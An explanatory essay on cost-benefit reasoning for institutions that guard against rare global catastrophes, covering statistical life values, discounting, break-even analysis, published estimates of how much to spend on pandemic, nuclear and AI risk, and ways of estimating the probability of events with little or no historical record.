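# Cost-Benefit Reasoning about Institutions that Guard against Rare Global Catastrophes

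## The decision and the terms used to describe it

A government that helps pay for a defence against worldwide catastrophe spends a known amount every year to protect against a loss that may never come. Nobody can be certain whether the spending helped if a century passes without a nuclear war or a great pandemic, though it will look trivial compared with the loss if a catastrophe does happen. Economists and lawyers have tried to measure the expense and the protection on the same scale, mostly by adapting a method that governments already use for road safety and clean-air rules.

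The money pays for a global risk institution, meaning a standing body, treaty system or shared stock of capacity meant to lower the chance or the harm of a worldwide catastrophe. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states are keeping their agreements on the peaceful use of nuclear material. The Biological Weapons Convention outlaws biological weapons, but it has a small staff and no power to investigate suspected breaches. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear test explosions but has not yet come into force. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, list all three among the things the US government could strengthen to reduce catastrophic risk. The sums can be small. One proposal they cite would raise the Biological Weapons Convention's budget to $80 million a year.

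Much of the modern debate goes back to *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by Richard Posner, then a US appeals judge. Posner picked out four dangers (asteroid impacts, an accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism) and argued that cost-benefit analysis could handle them even with very rough numbers, and that on those numbers governments were doing too little. Parson (2007), in a long review titled *The Big One*, found the conclusion persuasive but thought it rested more on separate arguments for each danger than on a common method. In Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, Posner attributed the neglect partly to politicians' limited terms of office, which tend to make them discount a once-in-a-century disaster because it probably won't arrive in any given decade.

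### Expected value, lives and time

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, applied it to the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. If a wave of that size kills 250,000 people once a century on average, the expected toll is 2,500 deaths a year, and this is the figure to compare with the yearly cost of protection. Sirens and public education are easily worth their cost. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but outside the most exposed areas it probably costs more than it is worth. A risk that seems negligible in any one year can also be substantial over several decades. Engineers put the yearly chance of the flood that hit New Orleans in 2005 at 0.33%, which Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, points out is almost 10% over thirty years.

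Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's gains and costs in money, usually by using expected values and discounting future amounts. It values gains by willingness to pay, the most that a person or society would give up to obtain them. For deaths, the usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) gives the example of people who will pay at most $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. A hundred thousand such people would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million, though this is not a price on any particular person's life.

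Analysts estimate the $90 from how much more workers earn in dangerous jobs, from what people pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets, or from surveys. US agencies tend to use the wage studies and European ones surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley. Both methods have problems. A car worker can hardly know the exact risk on the production line, as Sunstein says, and has many other reasons for taking the job. Survey evidence can be thin. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that allowed analysts to count a child's life at twice an adult's, partly because the case for it rested on only four survey studies, as the commission explained in the Federal Register (2026).

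The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates yearly, currently gives the value of a statistical life as $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Its central figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Two careful analysts can therefore differ by more than a factor of two in how they value the same deaths, even if they agree on the probability of those deaths.

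The discount rate is the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future costs and benefits. They discount because people prefer to have things sooner and because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere. Discounting an amount due in *t* years at a rate *r* means dividing it by (1 + *r*)^*t*. A loss of $100 thirty years away counts as $41 at 3% and $13 at 7%, the two rates in the US government's 2003 guidance for regulators. A 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and started from 2%, as the National Law Review reported, but the government rescinded the revision in early 2025 and went back to the 2003 text. Britain's rate was 3.5% in February 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, with lower rates for effects more than thirty years away.

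All of this requires an estimate of the catastrophe's probability. Astronomers track asteroids and geologists study old impacts, so Parson could report that a rock one to two kilometres across strikes the Earth once every 100,000 to one million years. That range is wide, but the risk is known and there is a record of past impacts. There is no such record for the accelerator accident. Most physicists consider it extremely unlikely, but when one team tried to put an upper bound on its yearly probability, the result ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion depending on the assumptions.

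Deep uncertainty describes situations like this second one, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that yields them. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. Sunstein adds a worse condition, ignorance, in which officials cannot even specify the possible outcomes. He also notes that a government can have only a range of probabilities even when each official has a single estimate, for example when some officials trust a study and others think it worthless.

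### The formula and a running example

For an institution that makes a catastrophe less likely, the basic formula is

net benefit = (fall in probability × loss) − cost

where the fall in probability and the cost cover the same period, usually a year.

A hypothetical institution costs $2 billion a year and guards against a catastrophe that has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and would cost $100 trillion. Without the institution, the expected loss is 0.1% of $100 trillion, or $100 billion a year. The institution cuts the risk by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%, so its benefit is 0.01% of $100 trillion, or $10 billion a year. Subtracting its cost leaves $8 billion a year.

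Relative and absolute reductions in risk are easy to confuse. Absolute changes in a probability are measured in percentage points. Cutting this 0.1 percent risk by a tenth lowers it by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $10 billion a year. Cutting it by 0.1 percentage points would eliminate it and be worth $100 billion a year.

At $14.2 million per life, the $100 trillion figure corresponds to about seven million deaths, with nothing added for economic damage. A worldwide catastrophe could kill far more people than that, so the figure is not extravagant. The result also depends little on the discount rate, as long as each year's spending buys that year's protection. If every payment instead took ten years to have its effect, the $10 billion benefit would be worth $7.4 billion at a 3% discount rate and $5.1 billion at 7%, still well above the cost.

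Some institutions make a catastrophe less harmful without changing its probability, as a stock of vaccines might. The calculation is nearly the same. The expected benefit is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the loss that the institution would prevent. At a yearly probability of 0.1%, preventing a tenth of the $100 trillion loss is again worth $10 billion a year.

### Break-even reasoning

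Nobody could really know that the institution cuts the risk by a tenth, so it is often easier to start from the cost and calculate the break-even risk reduction, which is the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe at which an institution repays its cost. In the example, it is $2 billion divided by $100 trillion, which is 0.002 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk. An analyst can find a threshold for each of the other inputs in the same way, holding the rest at their assumed values.

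| Input | Assumed value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk removed | 10% | 2% |
| Yearly probability of catastrophe | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
| Loss if it happens | $100 trillion | $20 trillion |

Suppose one official puts the yearly probability at 0.05% and another puts it at 1%. The first would estimate a net benefit of $3 billion a year and the second $98 billion, but they can still agree to pay because both probabilities are above the break-even probability of 0.02%. The break-even probability is often more useful than the net benefit because people only have to judge whether the actual probability is above or below it. Shulman and Thornley use the same reasoning when they say their risk estimates need not be accurate, since it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value.

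US regulators already reason this way about benefits they cannot quantify. Under the 2003 guidance, they should work out how small those benefits could be before a rule's net benefits fall to zero. Sunstein thinks this method, called break-even analysis, helps most when someone can set a lower or upper bound on the missing number. For example, a property company that needs $800 a month from each new apartment can go ahead without forecasting its own rents if it knows that worse apartments nearby rent for $900. Where there is neither a bound nor a comparable case, Sunstein expects break-even analysis mainly to show what information is missing.

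In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that officials who cannot estimate a risk will do much better at setting bounds on it. Agencies failed to anticipate that terrorists might use airliners as weapons, or that a tsunami might lead to a reactor meltdown. Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to pass the threshold. Suppose the loss in the example has a 90% chance of being $10 trillion, which is below the $20 trillion threshold in the table, and a 10% chance of being $500 trillion. The expected loss is then $59 trillion, so the institution's expected benefit is almost three times its cost.

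The thresholds can also mislead in the other direction, because errors multiply. If the probability, the loss and the share of risk removed are each half of what the table assumes, each is still well above its own threshold. Together, however, they reduce the benefit to $1.25 billion a year, which is less than the institution costs.

Posner's book uses a cruder, related method, which Posner called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It divides yearly spending on a danger by the loss the danger would cause, and treats the result as the yearly probability implied by that spending. The United States was then spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. Posner valued the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, so the spending implied a yearly probability of roughly 1 in 800 million. The actual estimate was about 1 in 250,000, and Posner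 concluded that the country should spend more. Parson agrees about asteroids but points out that the calculation leaves out the effect of the spending. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, even if the estimated probability is far higher than the implied one.

### Four weak points

The probability of a catastrophe is often a judgement based on little or no record, and informed people's estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The loss may have no defensible upper limit. If its distribution has a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they grow, the worst cases can dominate the whole calculation, as Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The institution's effect depends on which disasters would have happened without it, and nobody can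 observe that directly. The decision rule is also open to dispute. A government could reject expected value in favour of, for instance, maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

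## Expected-value calculations of how much to spend

Several researchers have used this arithmetic to estimate how much governments should spend. Shulman and Thornley priced a package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, modelled the share of national income that people should give up to make AI safer. Both conclude that governments spend far too little, and neither relies on the value of future generations. Their conclusions are therefore open to people who disagree about how bad it would be if future generations never existed, since nearly everyone agrees that the deaths of billions of living people would be terrible.

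### A package of American measures

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their proposed package covers protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and the items they list add up to $319.6 billion. About $300 billion of that would address pandemic risk, and roughly $10 billion each would address the risks from nuclear war and AI.

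They then assume that the package cuts the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, and the rest of the calculation is multiplication.

1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion would kill any given American with a probability of at least 5/9. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
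2. Across 330 million Americans, this comes to 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. To be cautious, they suppose that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. Discounting for ten years at 7% reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

The package's benefit of $646 billion is about 1.6 times its cost of $400 billion, assuming it reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would break even at a reduction of roughly 0.06 percentage points (0.1 × $400 billion / $646 billion), a little under two-thirds of the assumed amount.

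The calculation ignores everyone outside the United States, although reducing the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million expected lives worldwide. It also hardly depends on people not yet born, because about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion, which alone exceeds the cost.

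Shulman and Thornley support the figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment rather than a measurement. They imagine an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours in 2025 but differ in the things we are uncertain about, with each possibility as common as the evidence suggests it is likely. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 of these worlds, and they consider this a low bar. The exercise makes the figure easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. Whether the bar is low depends on how many of the worlds would suffer a catastrophe without the package. On the risk estimates they use, which come mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, about 18 in every 1,000 would. The package would then have to prevent one catastrophe in 18 to achieve the reduction they assume, or one in 30 to break even. If the true risk is a tenth as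 large, it would have to prevent a third of all catastrophes to break even.

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate than 0.1. This raises the ratio of benefit to cost to about 8 (they say only that it is over 5). If they also use the Department of Transportation's central figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio is just over 20. But a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more than a quarter of all the risk they estimate for the decade, which is a lot to expect from one country's spending. The benefit also barely exceeds the cost when they value lives by the year of healthy life, as health economists often do.

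| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life, 7% discount rate, risk cut by 0.1 points | $646 billion | 1.6 | 0.062 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 1.3 | 0.077 |
| $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% discount rate, risk cut by 0.1 points | $412 billion | 1.03 | 0.097 |
| $7 million per life, 7% discount rate, risk cut by 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | 8 | 0.062 |
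| $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate, risk cut by 0.5 points | $8.05 trillion | 20 | 0.025 |

A package can have a good ratio overall even if some parts of it are not worth buying. If the $20 billion for nuclear war and AI produced the entire 0.1 percentage points, the package would pass the test even though the $300 billion for pandemics did nothing to prevent a global catastrophe.

Shulman and Thornley also argue separately for the pandemic measures, without forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate puts the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. They put that chance at about 1% a year, so this cut would remove a fifth of the risk. They think that would be easy, but here too they assume the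 measures' effect. If they are right, the pandemic measures pay for themselves, and the remaining $20 billion only has to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.003 percentage points.

### How much of national income to spend on AI risk

Jones begins with COVID-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mainly by limiting their own economic activity. Jones does not claim that this was the right amount, but many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. The value of a statistical life also suggests that spending should be high. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000).

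The model has a single representative person who divides an income between consumption and making AI safer. A catastrophe may happen once, at the end of a period that Jones usually sets at ten years. If it doesn't happen, the person enjoys the rest of a normal life. The person should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would have done as consumption. Economists call the equation that holds at this point the first-order condition, and Jones rearranges it into

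*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where *s* is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Risk is the probability of catastrophe that remains at that level of spending. The value of life is the value of the person's remaining years, measured in years of current consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a $10 million life is worth around 180 years of consumption.

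Jones first multiplies an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180, all meant to be cautious figures. The product is 1.8%, so spending about 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

Optimal spending is much higher in the full model. In its baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

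The increase from 1.8% to 15.8% comes entirely from effectiveness, which is 0.01 in the rough calculation and 0.275 in the full model. Jones has no data for either number. The risk and the value of life can't explain the increase, because both are lower in the full model. The value of life drops to about 100 years of consumption because the person will be ten years older, the benefit is in the future, and heavy spending on safety leaves less to consume.

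Changing one assumption at a time puts the best share of GDP to spend between about 6% and 30%. Halving either the risk or the value of life lowers it to 8.3%, while doubling the risk raises it to 23.2%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9%. Making the spending more effective can also reduce the best share, to 12.5% in the case Jones reports, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the possible risk reduction.

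Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which ran the model ten million times with the uncertain inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as zero to 2% for the risk. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best share was zero in 13% of the runs.

The 8.1% is an average of ten million best choices, each made as if the true risk and effectiveness were known. A government has to pick one amount without knowing either, and the best single amount can be quite different from the average. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, with everything else as in the baseline. The best choices for those two risks are 0% and 23.2% of GDP, which average 11.6%. But the person in the model should act on the expected risk of 1% and spend 15.8%. If the risk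 instead has a three-in-four chance of being zero and a one-in-four chance of being 1%, the best choices average about 4% of GDP, but the best amount in the model for the expected risk of 0.25% is less than 1%.

### When the best amount is zero

The person should spend nothing if even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. Jones derives a simple test for this from three quantities:

- *W* is what people would pay to get rid of all the removable risk, in years of income. In the baseline, the removable risk is 0.5%, and the life at stake is worth about 120 years of income after allowing for ageing and discounting, so *W* is 0.6.
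- *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, which is 0.5 in the baseline.
- *T* is the number of years of spending, which is 10.

Spending a small share *s* of income each year for *T* years adds up to *sT* years of income. This eliminates roughly *ξsT* of the removable risk, which is worth *ξsTW*. Jones compares this benefit with a cost of *s*. Dividing both by *s* gives the result that nothing is worth spending if

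*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

In the baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the removable share of the risk were one-fifth as large, or the spending one-fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. The third of the simulations at zero are cases like these, where the risk is small or money can do little about it.

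This test seems to contain a mistake. Someone who gives up a share *s* of income every year for *T* years gives up *sT* years of income, but the test counts only *s*. If the cost covers the same ten years as the benefit, *T* cancels out and nothing is worth spending whenever *ξ* × *W* is less than 1. In the baseline that product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best amount would be zero. This makes intuitive sense, because people who would pay 60% of a year's income to remove all the removable risk should not pay a whole year's income to remove half of it.

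The same problem appears in dollars. The baseline recommends spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, which would cost about $134,000 per American. It would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, so the spending would cost around four times its benefit. This is probably because the model measures the value of life in single years of consumption but the spending in ten-year blocks.

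Correcting this would change the baseline result as much as dividing the risk by ten, because the formula multiplies the risk by the value of life. The 15.8% share would then be right for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% share for a risk of 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Those figures could still justify spending on this scale if they applied to the coming decade, although the survey question was not about a single decade. A risk of 1% would not justify it unless money buys more safety than Jones assumes. The simulations have the same problem, and after the correction many more of them would result in zero spending.

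The short argument about the $100,000 is unaffected. If people would pay that much to avoid a 1% risk, they could pay 5–10% of their income for ten to twenty years and be no worse off. But this is the most that would be worth paying to eliminate the whole risk, and a government can't use it to work out what a smaller programme would achieve.

A break-even calculation is more helpful here. Spending 1% of GDP for a decade, the amount Jones thinks is justified in most cases, costs about $8,500 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending has to lower each American's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points to break even. In Jones's baseline, it would lower the risk by only about 0.03 points.

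Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce risk. Their package costs about $1,200 per American and is supposed to lower each person's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same amount would lower it by about 0.005 points. Both estimates could be right at their own scale, since the first few billion dollars probably buy the best projects, while Jones chose a formula to cover spending of several trillion dollars a year. But this roughly tenfold gap is enough to change whether the spending is worthwhile, and no measurement would settle the question.

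### Replies to Jones

Economists who have responded to Jones mostly accept that the world should spend more, but question what the model leaves out. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) doubts that a value of life taken from road and aircraft safety fits a danger that could kill everyone. For a better comparison, Chevalier calculates the value of life implied by asteroid spending, which Posner had used to calculate an implied probability.

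By a generous estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion on finding asteroids and learning to deflect them. Chevalier guesses that this halved the risk of a strike that would devastate the country, from about 2.4 to 1.2 in a million per year. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each. Jones's corresponding figure is $7.5 million.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the price of one successful test mission doesn't show the most that the buyer would have paid. Chevalier's calculation also assumes that further spending would have reduced risk by as much per dollar, which Chevalier acknowledges may be wrong. Low spending would also be hard to interpret. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may just find tiny probabilities hard to think about. Public opposition is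 unlikely to explain the low budget, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier also points out that a country investing in AI safety cannot keep the benefit to itself, which gives each government a reason to let others pay.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast it develops. In Jones's model, AI arrives at the same speed whatever people spend on safety. If safety measures slow it down, they also delay medicines and other goods, and that delay could cost far more than the safety budget.

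In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans goes further and argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. The first claim seems too strong, because researchers also work on giving AI systems the right aims, understanding how they reach decisions and keeping control of them, though nobody knows how much risk this work removes.

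More money could even increase the risk. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than a thousand) asked how much risk reduction Jones assumes per dollar. The commenter noted that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of having increased it, and worried about what a sudden $100 billion a year would do. Jones's formula excludes any such increase because it assumes that more spending can only reduce risk.

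*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like Jones's assume a superintelligent AI with the wrong aims would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them. Lashkari raises the possibility that AI could do lasting damage without killing anyone, for example by concentrating economic and political power. Calculations based only on deaths omit this kind of damage.

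Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different method and also arrives at a very large number. It compares a future with risky AI to one in which AI is certain to bring abundance, but people give up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever, in exchange for that certainty. Even with the model's probabilities of disaster set at 1%, people should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption. Like Jones's $100,000, this is the most that would be worth paying if the money removed the risk completely. It doesn't account for how much safety spending actually reduces the risk.

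Actual spending is tiny by comparison. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 *New York Times* article, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. The estimate comes from databases of grants, so it may miss much of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI over a decade would be about ten times that rate, but only about 0.3% of Jones's 1% of GDP over the same period. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not name the right amount, but that it is much larger than what we spend now. That claim is easier to defend than a recommendation to spend 8% or 15.8% of GDP, because it requires only that the next few billion dollars be well spent.

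### Counting future generations

The case for spending looks very strong when future generations are counted. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny estimated that a hypothetical $20 billion programme to detect and deflect asteroids would save years of life at about $2.50 each. Health economists often accept treatments that cost $50,000 or more per year of healthy life. Matheny's figure implies 8 billion expected life-years, nearly all of them lived by people not yet born. Newberry later built on this estimate in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*.

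Shulman and Thornley think governments should not use this comparison. The usual limits on what a health service will pay reflect the value that people place on their own lives and health. Matheny's figure includes an enormous number of possible future people, whom those limits were never meant to cover. A government that funded everything passing this test would spend far more than most of its citizens would accept.

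Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of the calculation mainly because they think a policy based on the value of future lives would be democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it going. Many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. If a government did accept that premise, almost any cut in the risk of extinction would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now. The government might cut pensions and medical care to pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or to build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation.

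Their argument works against giving future people full weight, but it doesn't show that governments should give them none. Jones counted only one future generation, the same size as the present population, and valued each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today. This triples what is at stake and raises the baseline estimate from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. The baseline is unreliable for the reasons above, but the comparison shows that moderate concern for future people can increase recommended spending without making it unlimited.

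A discount rate is another way to limit the weight of future generations, but over long periods it gives results that few people would accept. In *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture that draws on Jones's estimates, the minister and economist Andrew Leigh points out that at 5% a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. A lower rate gives distant generations more weight, but brings back the problem of how much the present generation can be asked to sacrifice.

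Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much weight future people get, by counting what people now alive are willing to pay for the sake of future generations as well as for their own safety. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects that do little for the present population, such as refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. They expect this approach to achieve nearly as much as a policy that gave future people full weight, because most of the best ways to prevent extinction would already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and further spending would reduce the risk by less and less.

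## Estimating the probability of a catastrophe with little or no record

Every calculation so far has required an estimate of the catastrophe's probability. A break-even test needs a less precise estimate, but even showing that the yearly probability is above the running example's threshold of 0.02% is hard for something that has never happened.

### Counting quiet years

Suppose an event has the same probability *p* every year, independently of what happened before. The chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore treat 3/*n* as a 95% upper limit on the yearly probability. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude from a run of operations without a disaster that disasters don't happen.

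Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. After 80 years without such use, the upper limit on the annual probability is 3/80, or 3.75%, which would mean about a one-in-three chance of nuclear war every decade. Much smaller probabilities are also consistent with the record.

| Yearly probability of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
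| 1% | 45% |
| 3.75% | 5% |

To show by counting alone that the yearly probability is below 0.02%, the world would need 15,000 years without a nuclear war.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the actual probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback prefer to start from a prior, which describes how likely each possible value seemed before the data, and then update it. A prior centred on the old agent's risk leads to an estimate of 0.022%.

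Nuclear war has no older counterpart whose record could help us estimate its probability. A prior that treats every yearly probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an estimate of 1.2% a year after 80 years without a nuclear war, and another standard prior gives 0.6%. Winkler and colleagues show that other supposedly neutral priors can bring the estimate arbitrarily close to zero. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand.

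The assumption of a constant probability is also doubtful. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) points out that only one country had nuclear weapons in 1945, and that the danger rises and falls with international politics.

### What survivors can observe

Another problem with counting years without a catastrophe is that anyone who does the count will find that humanity has survived, however large the risk was. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be alive to count. Baum and colleagues, citing earlier work by Milan Ćirković and others, conclude that the true risk is probably higher than the record suggests.

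The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues against this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. The dispute is about whether our own survival counts as evidence. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is either 1% or 0.1%, and both initially seem equally likely. Humanity's chance of surviving 80 years is 45% at the higher risk and 92% at the lower. If survival is ordinary evidence, surviving those 80 years raises the probability of the lower risk from 50% to 67%. If survivors have to take their survival for granted, the probability stays at 50%.

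Treating survival as evidence seems more reasonable than ignoring it. A prisoner who lives through a firing squad can sensibly suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death. But the choice has only a modest effect in this example, where the expected yearly risk is 0.39% if survival counts as evidence and 0.55% if it doesn't. The problem is also less serious for smaller disasters, because a war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave many survivors to record it.

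Physicists worried about particle accelerators have partly made up for the lack of a record by looking at other stars. If collisions could start a runaway reaction, cosmic rays should have started some already, and astronomers would see stars exploding more often than they do. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* describes one team that used the observed rate of supernovae to put an upper bound on the chance of disaster of 2 in 100 million, or 2 in a million on its most pessimistic assumptions. With 8 billion people alive, even the smaller bound allows for up to 160 expected deaths. Another team removed the reassuring language from its paper and declined to judge what bound would be acceptable.

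### Near misses

Near misses contain information that a count of wars leaves out. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents that may have threatened to turn into nuclear war, and sorted the possible routes to war into 14 scenarios. They did not estimate a probability, because they thought doing so would require too much guesswork.

They do describe an earlier model by Martin Hellman, who had tried to estimate the yearly chance that a crisis like the one over Cuba leads to a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. It multiplies four numbers:

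1. Events that could start such a crisis happen at a rate of 0.06 a year.
2. About a third of them turn into a crisis.
3. Between 10% and 50% of crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon.
4. Between 10% and 50% of those uses escalate to full-scale war.

The product is between about 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The lower end happens to match the running example's break-even probability.

The historical record supports only the first two numbers, and only weakly. Hellman's rate of 0.06 comes from three events, so one more or one fewer would change the result by a third. The last two numbers have no record at all, and historians disagree about how close past crises came to war. During the Cuban crisis, American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the captain ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to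 allow the launch, while in others the submarine was never close to firing. Some researchers think many incidents nearly led to war, but Bruno Tertrais has argued that none has come close since 1945. A false alarm that officers caught in time can support either view, since it shows both that false alarms happen and that people catch them.

The US National Academies reviewed these methods for the Defense Department. Their *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concluded that expert judgement is often all that analysts have. The committee was unsure how useful an estimate of overall risk would be to policymakers, but was more hopeful about narrower comparisons, such as how much different investments would reduce the risk.

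### Extrapolating from smaller events

If small disasters are common enough to count, their sizes may follow a pattern that extends to larger ones. Extrapolating from such a pattern works well for asteroids. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide.

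Researchers have done something similar with past epidemics and wars. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) fits a model to the wars between states from 1823 to 2003. If wars keep breaking out at the same rate and their sizes follow the same distribution, there is a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. The long peace since 1945 is consistent with this estimate, because most histories simulated from the model contain a stretch at least as long and as peaceful.

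The weak point of extrapolating from past events is the assumption that the same process continues. Nuclear weapons may have made great wars rarer through deterrence, and they have certainly made them potentially much larger, but we can't estimate either effect by fitting a model to past wars. The method hardly works at all for AI. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only from current systems, which are not the ones people are worried about.

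### When the calculation may be wrong

For some dangers, theory can provide an estimate when there is no record. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues against taking such small estimates at face value, because the chance of a mistake in the underlying argument is much larger.

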